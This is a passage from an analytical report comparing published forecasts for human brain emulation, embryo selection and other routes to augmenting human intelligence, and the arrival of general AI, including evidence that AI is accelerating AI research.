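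The Allen Institute's statement adds little independent evidence to the 2025 survey of the field that Schons led, so the two should not count as separate forecasts. The institute's article reports on that survey, and one of the institute's own investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the survey. The article repeats the estimate of three to eight years for small animals and describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

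In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people for possible revival. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. They answered without a deadline, assuming that technology keeps advancing and that the preserved brains survive in the meantime. The 62% is therefore an estimate of whether the method can ever work and doesn't include a date.

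The practitioners did date one preliminary step. Everyone who answered thought it at least 50% likely that by 2040 researchers would show, in several donated human brains, that a preservation method keeps the wiring traceable throughout. The method has already passed that test in pigs and rabbits. Copying a particular person would require preservation of this quality, followed by scanning and modelling. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field tend to be optimists and often have careers or money at stake. McKenzie and Kendziorra, who both work for organisations that preserve brains, also co-wrote the survey of neuroscientists, yet that survey produced the latest date of all.

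Other experts doubt that any date is warranted. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to a book by Bostrom, cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to work at the level of molecules. Sandberg's model partly supports him. Under the model, emulation will probably never be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ million instructions per second, roughly the amount needed to track the brain's proteins. Jones and Sandberg disagree mainly about how likely it is that an emulation needs that much detail.

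### Why the dates are so far apart

The gap exists partly because Schons's dates are for a generic brain, whereas the neuroscientists gave dates for something close to a copy of one individual. Proposals to copy trusted AI safety researchers depend on the second kind of emulation, so the survey's definition fits them better, and the late 2040s are too early a date to plan on.

The forecasts also treat funding differently. Schons describes a funded project, costing tens of billions of dollars for the human stage, while the neuroscientists had to guess whether anyone would pay for one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping fields. Someone could accept Schons's account of what a well-funded programme could do and still choose a date in the next century because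 they expect nobody to fund it.

The largest disagreement is over how long it will take to get from mouse to human emulation. The neuroscientists expect it to take sixty years, from 2065 to 2125, while Schons's central case is ten to twenty years. He treats the human brain largely as a bigger version of the same engineering problem, for which the equipment and methods will already exist. The neuroscientists' answers suggest that they expect the human brain to present new difficulties, or doubt that anyone will pay for so large an increase in scale. The survey had no question about their reasons, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

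The dates also depend on who is asked. Schons spent a year studying the field and talking to people who had chosen to work in or near it, a group likely to think the goal achievable. Most of the neuroscientists had no such commitment, but they may not have followed the recent fall in mapping costs. Their survey closed seven months before Google Research released PATHFINDER, the tracing program that Schons counts among the breakthroughs that changed his mind after he had found the whole idea absurd in 2023. A repeat of the survey might therefore produce earlier dates, though a single tool for tracing neurons would not resolve the doubts about memory.

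The forecasters also differ in how they account for help from AI. Sandberg's model has no term for it, and the survey left respondents to make their own assumptions. Schons expects AI to bring large gains in some places, but doubts that they will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Tissue takes time to process however good the software is, and specialists need years of lab practice. His estimate of the late 2040s therefore includes only a modest contribution from AI. In *Futures with Digital Minds (2025)*, a collection of expert forecasts, the experts allow that AI could speed up emulation, but they expect emulation in the distant future or after general AI, if at all.

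### The record of past promises

No serious research group's forecast of human brain emulation has come true, and at least one prominent promise has passed its deadline. In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said at a TED conference that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. The project's model of rat cortex eventually had about 1/20,000 as many neurons as a human brain.

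Markram later helped launch the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and also did not produce a working model of a human brain. One expert in *Futures with Digital Minds* lists a branch of it among projects that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals", and the experts' summary cites this record as a reason to expect no emulation soon.

This is good evidence against dates from people who are raising money for a project, but weaker evidence against the estimates in the table. Markram allowed himself ten years when nobody had mapped even a fruit fly's brain. Sandberg's model, published the year after the Human Brain Project began, gave almost no chance of success before 2030, which looks right so far. Schons is closer to Markram's position, since his essay also argues for investment, but he allows for a possible delay of decades.

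Experts' forecasts are not always too optimistic. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected mapping a mouse brain to take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Nobody will know which forecast was closer until someone maps a whole mouse brain.

Animal emulations will test the forecasts long before any human emulation could. On Schons's timetable, a validated emulation of a fly or a young fish should exist by 2034 at the latest. His dates for mice and humans are conditional on that success, so they would lose their basis if no such emulation exists by then. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would be equally strong evidence against the neuroscientists' forecast, since their median answer gives only a 10% chance of one by 2045.

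## How soon human intelligence could be raised

Unlike human brain emulation, augmentation already exists in a weak form. Several companies will rank a couple's embryos by predicted traits, and choosing by predicted intelligence might add a few IQ points. Anything stronger depends on techniques that do not yet work reliably in humans. Most published forecasts are about when one of those techniques will reach a milestone, such as the first usable egg grown from stem cells. Augmented researchers would come much later, because the children would first have to grow up.

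### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. In embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo before the transfer, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score transferred first.

The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score. In the model used by Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, it comes to roughly

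gain in IQ points = 15 × r × 0.71 × k.

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The factor 0.71 (one divided by the square root of two) accounts for siblings' scores varying less than those of unrelated people. k is how many standard deviations the best of a group usually is above the group's average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Since k rises slowly, extra embryos soon add little. Karavani and colleagues estimate that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain of ten, but an exact calculation gives 2.1 times.

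The best-known early estimate comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average. They assumed that the standard deviation among siblings is 7.5 points and that the test can measure all of that variation. In the formula above, this is equivalent to a score that explains half of the variance in IQ, whereas the recent score that Benson-Tilsen cites explains about 12%.

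Karavani and colleagues used a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in intelligence. They randomly paired the genomes of young Greek men to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated ten or more embryos for each. The highest-scoring of ten embryos was predicted to exceed the average by about 3 IQ points. With five embryos, a typical yield for one round of IVF, the predicted gain was about 2.5 points.

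Other estimates fall between these two. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the upper limit for ten embryos at 9 points, assuming that scores eventually capture everything common gene variants can explain, about a third of the variance. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates 6 points from heritability measured within families. This is the right measure for embryos because an ordinary score partly reflects the advantages of a person's childhood home, which siblings share.

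| Estimate | Assumption about the score | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Reads all genetic differences between siblings | 11.5 points |
| Branwen, upper limit | Captures every effect of common variants | 9 points |
| The Infinitesimal | Reaches the limit set by within-family heritability | 6 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | Explains 4.3% of the variance | 3 points |

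For a score that explains 12%, the formula gives 4.3 points with five embryos and 5.7 with ten. *How to Make Superbabies* claims 3 to 7 points for Heliospect's service, about the range the formula gives for three to twenty embryos. But these figures assume that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, and that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, which often doesn't happen. When Branwen allowed for the embryos that patients lose to chromosome faults, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, the expected gain with a 2016 score fell to 0.39 to 0.68 points.

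The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues consider a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15% of the variance. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of falling below the population average.

Embryo selection is nevertheless the only reprogenetic method with paying customers. Genomic Prediction and Herasight, two other companies described in Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, help parents compare embryos by overall health. British law permits screening only for serious disease. Shai Carmi, a senior author of the 2019 study, thought bigger gains for IQ might be possible "in 20 years or so", according to PET's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. That would be around 2039. But even a genetic score that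 explained half the variance in IQ, used to pick the best of 1,000 embryos, would add only about 24 points, less than a quarter of the 105 points (seven standard deviations) that Benson-Tilsen wants.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Doctors can collect only a few eggs at a time, which limits how many embryos parents can choose from. In vitro gametogenesis would remove that limit. A laboratory would turn blood or skin cells into stem cells, which can become any tissue, and then turn those into eggs or sperm. One couple could have hundreds of embryos, and an embryo's own cells could be made into eggs and sperm for another round of selection.

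Katsuhiko Hayashi, a Japanese biologist, did this with mouse eggs in 2016, and the pups grew up healthy and had young of their own. The most advanced claim for human eggs comes from Conception, a Californian company. *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) reports that the company's scientists turned blood cells into stem cells and grew them into miniature ovaries. Some of the cells inside became primary oocytes, an early stage of the egg, and started meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes.

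These eggs are still immature, and the evidence so far is the company's own account. According to Business Standard's *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*, Conception has not yet grown the surrounding follicles from their earliest stage to their last, and it plans more animal tests and extensive safety studies before any clinical use. When a woman asked its chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, whether she should hold off on freezing more eggs, he said that freezing them was probably still a good idea.

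A team at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs another way, by putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then using a drug to make the egg expel half of the chromosomes. They made 82 eggs. About 9% of those they fertilised reached the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, but all the embryos had chromosome errors, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana*. Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs* reports that the team expects to need at least another decade, which means 2035 or later. The method could help infertile women, but it uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would not provide the hundreds of eggs that stronger selection needs.

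Work on sperm is at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania grew human stem cells into early sperm-forming cells inside live mice. A few began meiosis but none matured, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Hayashi predicted in 2025 that laboratories could produce viable human sperm by about 2032, according to Madhyamam's *Scientists say lab grown sperm and eggs just a few years away*. Some groups claim to have made human sperm in the laboratory already, but Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, considers it too early to sell the technique.

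The most useful public forecast comes from the website Metaculus, where the median forecaster expected the first live birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm by 2033, according to an April 2024 record in *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier optimism is a reason to treat this forecast with caution. Sparrow (2013), an ethicist, wrote that recent results suggested viable human eggs and sperm from stem cells in the "not-too-distant future", and thirteen years later nobody has produced a healthy embryo from them. A first birth would not show whether the method is safe for thousands of children. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and mistakes in those marks may not show until well after birth.

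### Selecting over several generations, or by chromosome

If scientists could make working eggs and sperm from stem cells, a laboratory could repeat selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. It would choose the best embryos, make new eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these to create more embryos, and start again. Shulman and Bostrom expected each round to take six months or less.

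If the laboratory picks the best of a hundred embryos each round using the 12% score, the formula gives a gain of about 9 points a round. Strong augmentation, a gain of 105 points, would then take twelve rounds, or six years. With ten embryos a round, it would take nineteen rounds and more than nine years. These figures are a rough illustration, because crossing unrelated embryos would restore some variation and speed up the gains, whereas repeated selection uses up variation and makes the score less accurate.

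Branwen also imagined about a dozen generations, at a cost of $1 million to $100 million. In his comparison of methods, based on the science of 2016–17, he put repeated selection more than ten years away, possibly decades, and warned that no trend in stem-cell research is regular enough to extrapolate. Parents might not want the result, because avoiding inbreeding takes many donors and the final embryo might be only distantly related to the couple who raise it.

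Chromosome selection would gain more in a single step. Each parent has two versions of every chromosome and normally passes on a random mixture of them. If a laboratory could choose the better version of each, it would make 44 choices for one child (22 ordinary chromosomes from each parent). Choosing the better of two improves each chromosome by 0.56 of a standard deviation on average. If chromosomes are passed on whole and matter about equally, the total gain is 0.56 × √44, or about 3.7 standard deviations of the score. With the 12% score, that is about 19 IQ points, compared with 5.7 for the best of ten embryos. With a score that explains a third of the variance, it is about 32 points, close to Branwen's estimate of two standard deviations.

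Selecting individual chromosomes would give a larger gain than selecting whole embryos, because an embryo's good and bad chromosomes largely cancel out, while a laboratory picking chromosomes one at a time can leave out the bad ones. But reading the DNA of a sperm or egg normally destroys it, and nobody has a practical way to assemble chosen chromosomes into a new one. Branwen gave a question mark instead of a date for this method.

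### Editing an embryo

Embryo editing changes the DNA directly, usually with the cutting tool CRISPR. Children have been born from edited embryos since 2018, but those edits targeted a single gene, and intelligence depends on thousands. *Embryo editing*, a set of notes also by Branwen, puts the effect of the strongest variant in one 2015 study at about half an IQ point. A gain of 105 points would take more than 200 edits even if every variant were that strong, and nearly all are weaker.

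Each edit can also damage DNA elsewhere. Polygenic scores often rely on markers that only sit near the variant that affects the trait, and editing a marker does nothing. Bostrom suggested instead removing the harmful mutations that everyone carries. *SRG 4*, a guide to his chapter on the subject, calls this "spell-checking". It would still take many accurate edits.

It would be safer to edit stem cells in a dish, discard those with errors and make an embryo from one without errors. But this requires turning the edited cell into an egg, sperm or embryo, the same step that is holding back repeated selection. Some advocates expect a working method in five to eight years. More cautious estimates are that the full set of techniques will be ready for wide use in 15 to 30 years.

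### How far the gains can be extrapolated

Some advocates calculate that today's gene pool contains enough variation for a person with a predicted IQ of about 1,700. Suppose 20,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and the good and bad versions of each are equally common. Everyone carries two copies of each, so an average person has 20,000 good copies out of 40,000, with a standard deviation of 100. A genome with only good copies would have 20,000 more than average, or 200 standard deviations. If the genetic score explains a little over a quarter of the variance in IQ, that is roughly 1,600 extra points.

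Such an IQ has no clear meaning, because test designers define the scale by how rare a result is among real people. Even those who quote the figure accept that physical limits would apply long before that point. Their better argument is that selection can take a trait far outside its original range, as when breeders made chickens some 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors.

However, breeders weigh grown birds in every generation and breed from those that did well. A laboratory that ran twelve generations in a dish would see no adults until the end, so it could not tell whether the score had stopped working. The score could fail because variants that help separately may not help together, and because markers drift away from the genes they once tracked. Body weight may also be easier to increase than intelligence, just as it is easier to increase than running speed, which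 soon meets mechanical limits.

Benson-Tilsen's target is much lower than 1,700. Reaching it with the 12% score would take about 20 of those 200 standard deviations, so the gene pool contains enough variation if the effects keep adding up. The evidence that they do comes from living people and is strongest within their range. Raising the children of average parents by three or four standard deviations would keep them within that range, but raising them by seven would take them far outside it. The evidence therefore better supports a forecast of many people as able as today's best scientists than one of people far beyond them.

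### The years a child needs to grow up

Faster laboratory work cannot shorten childhood. According to Branwen, the first baby whose parents chose the embryo by a polygenic score was born in mid-2020 and is now six. The table uses illustrative dates, not forecasts, to follow two hypothetical programmes until the children are old enough to contribute to research, assumed to be age 20 to 25.

| Step | Method ready in 2035 | Usable eggs in 2033, then twelve rounds |
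|---|---|---|
| Selected embryos ready | 2035 | 2039 |
| First births | 2036 | 2040 |
| First research contributions | 2056–2061 | 2060–2065 |

The 2035 date for the first programme is optimistic if the programme relies on repeated selection. A laboratory would have to begin in 2029 to finish twelve six-month rounds by then, which is earlier than any of the forecasts above for usable eggs or sperm. Faster rounds, editing or chromosome selection could allow a later start, but none of these exists in the form required.

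Von Neumann published his first mathematics paper at 18, and children as gifted as he was could bring the first date forward to 2054. But the first births would probably be few, and a field needs more than a few teenage researchers. On these dates, reprogenetics would produce its first researchers in about 2064, the date Sandberg's simulation gives for the first human emulation, and several years after Schons's central date for one.

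Testing could add more years. Benson-Tilsen thinks that reprogenetics mostly doesn't need trials of the whole process, because billions of people already show how genes relate to intelligence, and stem-cell researchers can test their techniques on animals. This argument is persuasive for gains within the existing human range. Beyond that range, the first children would be the trial, and the results would take years. If doctors had to wait until the first group was ten before starting a second, the second group would not begin research until the late 2060s.

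### Augmenting adults

The first users of a method for raising intelligence in adults could be people who already know the research. But no such method has an equivalent of the polygenic score, which already predicts part of the result.

The best-known company working on implants is Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk and others. It put its first device into a human volunteer in January 2024. The device had 1,024 electrodes and let a man with paralysis control a computer by thought. This restored a lost ability, which is different from raising intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's threshold of a million connections is about a thousand times what this device has. He expects each tenfold increase to take several years of research. If each took five years, the third would be complete in 2041, and researchers would still have to work out how to use the connections. Bostrom also thought implants were unlikely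 to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks.

Gene editing in the living brain has to reach a large share of its billions of cells. The skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, make this difficult. Researchers can briefly open the barrier with ultrasound to let genes through, but better delivery would not help with genes that are no longer active in adults. Cell transplants would add new neurons or supporting cells, which would have to connect usefully with existing circuits. Drugs would be easiest to distribute, but no known drug makes healthy people much more intelligent.

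Benson-Tilsen argues that these methods would probably take decades too without funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His main reason is that researchers have little data on people whose adult brains were altered in different ways, whereas geneticists can compare huge numbers of people whose genes already differ. Testing an implant or a drug on one volunteer may take a year to produce a single result. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests with practice, which can hide a small effect or look like one. Animal experiments are of little help because no animal test measures human-like intelligence well.

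He also expects the experiments to be slow and to depend on one another. A new electrode or delivery method can take years to build, and once it works, a person might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking. The adult brain is less flexible than a child's because it has pruned many of its connections and fixed others. During childhood, development can compensate for small disturbances, so a genetic change is more likely to leave the whole system working. Reprogenetics can also draw on demand from IVF patients who want healthy children, but he sees no comparable market for adult enhancement.

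People who favour implants or adult editing can answer several of these points. A two-year trial takes longer than most laboratory work, but if it fails, researchers can change the design and try again without waiting for a child to grow up. Implants that help paralysed people could also attract investors long before any implant enhances intelligence, much as IVF helps fund research on eggs. Progress on making many edits at once would help both adult and embryo editing.

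Their strongest reply is that an adult programme can choose people who are already exceptional and trained. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate for adult gene editing is a gain of two or three standard deviations. Researchers who started four above average would then reach six or seven, close to his target for strong augmentation. Because they would already be adults, the programme could take until the mid-2050s and still match the first column of the table.

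The reply depends on a gain that nobody has produced, and on how many experiments have to be done in sequence. If each design took two years to build and test, an adult programme starting now could try about fifteen in succession before the mid-2050s. That would be plenty if the first few designs showed a clear effect that researchers could improve, but it might not be enough if they still had to discover how to raise adult intelligence at all, which looks closer to the current state of knowledge. Running trials in parallel would help, but would cost much more.

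Benson-Tilsen says he could easily be wrong and would probably join a well-funded adult programme if one existed. Others are less hopeful. One neuroscience student had expected substantial enhancement within 15 to 30 years, but changed the estimate to 50 to 75 after seeing how hard it was to get approval and support for research on healthy people rather than cures. Both ranges were guesses, because no adult method has yet produced a steady series of improvements from which to estimate a date.

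## When general AI may arrive and how it would change the other dates

The argument's second premise is that general AI will probably arrive before human emulation or a generation of augmented researchers. Central forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general AI range from 2027 to 2050. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some comes from forecasters using the same name for different events.

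### What the forecasts date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, revises its dates every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at software that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

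The group's dates changed little over the summer and a great deal in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member of the team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

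In July 2026, Ord gave the podcast host Robert Wiblin a later median date of 2038 for AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the pace of science and technology. He chose this threshold because alignment must be solved before AI reaches it. He said he could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, reports that the panel defines general AI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median answer in spring 2026 was 2050, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption the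 date would be later, because the panel gives some probability to general AI arriving after 2100 or never.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects general AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. His company is building the technology, and he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take it more seriously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that Metaculus forecasts for both a weak and a strong version of general AI have fallen from about fifty years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

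| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI does AI research better than the best people | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI replaces an AI company's software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, as of 2025 | AI meets set criteria, some including robotics | About 2030 |
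| Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at most non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

Only the last four rows cover something close to the general AI that would set the deadline for outside help. An AI that replaces programmers or researchers at one company may lead to general AI quickly, but that is a further prediction.

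### New evidence from inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that an index of the models' benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

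METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why a doubling of overall progress needs a much larger speed-up of research. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument runs as follows. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour has sped up, then

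speed-up of algorithmic progress = √(speed-up of labour).

Labour must therefore have sped up by a factor of four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough figure to ten. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about twelve in informal polls. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

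Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the trend in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Most of the methods use figures from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Outsiders also cannot check the evidence properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR found most useful.

Part of the speed-up has other explanations. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for much of the period. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up, but leave open how much came from AI. This could be compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company also spends money on staff and experiments. thezvi thinks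 the forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Why the same evidence gives dates decades apart

Differing definitions explain much of the disagreement among forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Rewording a question about the same event can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Even so, people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often disagree widely.

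Forecasters can disagree because AI's performance depends so much on the kind of task. They often use METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. At 80% success on real internal work, Naam finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

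Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task they complete 50% of the time, across different kinds of work. The horizon seems to be about twenty times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's own tasks. On randomly chosen work at AI companies, it is only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. The same systems may therefore manage tasks forty to sixty times longer when the work is easily checked software than when it is randomly chosen company work. Forecasters will choose an earlier date for general AI if they expect the rest of research to resemble the easily checked software tasks rather than the company work.

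An AI with a short horizon can still produce a large speed-up, however. Even if it often fails at a twenty-minute task when left alone, it can save an expert hours if the expert spots the failures and tries again. At Anthropic, people control the research and AI mostly assists them, so Naam's figures and METR's could both be right. They point to different dates because Naam asks how much AI can do by itself, while METR measures how fast people and AI progress together.

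Forecasters also have to choose which curve to fit to the data and what endpoint to use. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to fully replace a programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, though that method still needs an endpoint.

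Forecasters' past errors give some reason to think the 2050 median is too late, but they do not establish 2027 as the right date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. However, these were mostly predictions about the near future, and someone can underestimate next year's benchmark scores without being wrong about how many decades general AI needs.

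### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen objects to confidence in an early date, such as a probability above 80% that general AI will arrive within 15 years. He sees no convincing case that researchers have already found the main ideas general AI requires. In his view, people who are confident rely mostly on the observations that AI's abilities have risen quickly and that AI now helps with AI research.

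His answer to the first is that present systems mostly reuse human skill. They learned from huge amounts of text in which people had already worked things out, and they are good at roughly the things for which many human examples exist. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), speed and easy copying add to what they can do. But people still learn from far fewer examples and are better at inventing useful concepts. Rapid progress at absorbing what people already know may therefore be weak evidence of how soon AI will match them in these abilities.

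Results on new problems make the strong form of this view harder to maintain. Ord and Wiblin discussed one case, in which an AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. In November, thezvi reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, but if the claim is true, the AI had no human proof to copy.

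A narrower version of the objection still applies, because in these cases people had already stated the problem and decided that it mattered. Ord doubts that AI can yet choose interesting questions or create new theories. For instance, before Claude Shannon founded information theory, nobody could have asked most of the questions it answers. Computers can also check results in mathematics, and Redwood Research finds the longest horizons on tasks that are easy to check. A new approach to general intelligence may not be as easy to check.

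Benson-Tilsen's second answer is that coding does not limit the most important research, so faster coding will not bring general AI much closer unless it is already close. METR's findings weaken this. If coding were half of a researcher's work, making it instantaneous would only double their output. A tenfold speed-up, if Cotra's figure is anywhere near right, would require AI to help with most of the job. But according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training without people, and Benson-Tilsen considers that part of the work decisive.

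People who agree on what AI still lacks also disagree about when general AI will arrive. Hassabis names continuous learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems, which overlaps with Benson-Tilsen's list, but he expects general AI within three years. He thinks researchers will solve these problems soon, while Benson-Tilsen thinks solving them may take ideas that nobody has had. Ord thinks the main uncertainty about AI improving itself is likewise whether it takes only many small adjustments, which current systems may manage, or rare creative ideas.

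The remaining argument is a good one against near-certainty that general AI will arrive soon. It is compatible with Ord's median of 2038, since a 50% chance by 2038 need not rise to 80% by 2041. It is a much weaker argument for expecting general AI after 2060, roughly when it would have to arrive for most augmented children to begin research first. Someone can accept all of Benson-Tilsen's doubts and still think there is a substantial probability of general AI in the next five years.

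### How fast general AI could produce an emulation

If general AI comes first, human emulation may arrive sooner, because software could take over proofreading, the analysis of experiments and much of the design work. The LessWrong memo on emulation describes what would still take time even with superintelligent help.

Laboratories would first need to collect data on the update rules from neurons grown in a dish, which take one to three months to mature. With more equipment, they could grow more dishes at once, but each would still take as long, and answering any question raised by the first batch would mean waiting for another. Simulating the molecules would avoid the wait. With present algorithms, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though AI might find better algorithms.

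Chemical reactions limit how quickly a brain can be scanned. In expansion microscopy, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block needs four or five days of embedding, swelling, staining and imaging, most of it spent waiting for reactions to finish. Preparing a whole brain would take at least several weeks, according to the memo, however many robots did the work.

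Nobody could repeat the human scan on the same brain, so a trial on at least one complete mouse brain would have to come first. Even by an optimistic estimate, each cycle of building, testing and correcting takes two months. Checking whether the emulated mouse learns like a living one could take much longer, because the living mouse cannot be sped up.

The human scan would take about a year with 16,000 fast microscopes that do not yet exist, or three months with 64,000. Factories now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo treats expanding production as a modest industrial project that could proceed alongside the biological work. That is plausible if the instrument is simple and the mouse trials do not force a change in its design.

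Most of these stages have to happen in order. The neuron experiments must produce some results before a mouse trial can be informative, and the mouse trial must succeed before anyone scans a person. According to the memo, the whole sequence would take about six months at the very best, assuming that simulations largely work, every stage succeeds on the first attempt, and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. More than a year is more likely, and a careful team might add a monkey trial.

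Failed attempts add up quickly. Suppose a batch of neurons, a mouse trial and a human scan each take two months. If all three succeed at the first attempt, the work takes six months. If the neurons and the mice each need three rounds, it takes fourteen.

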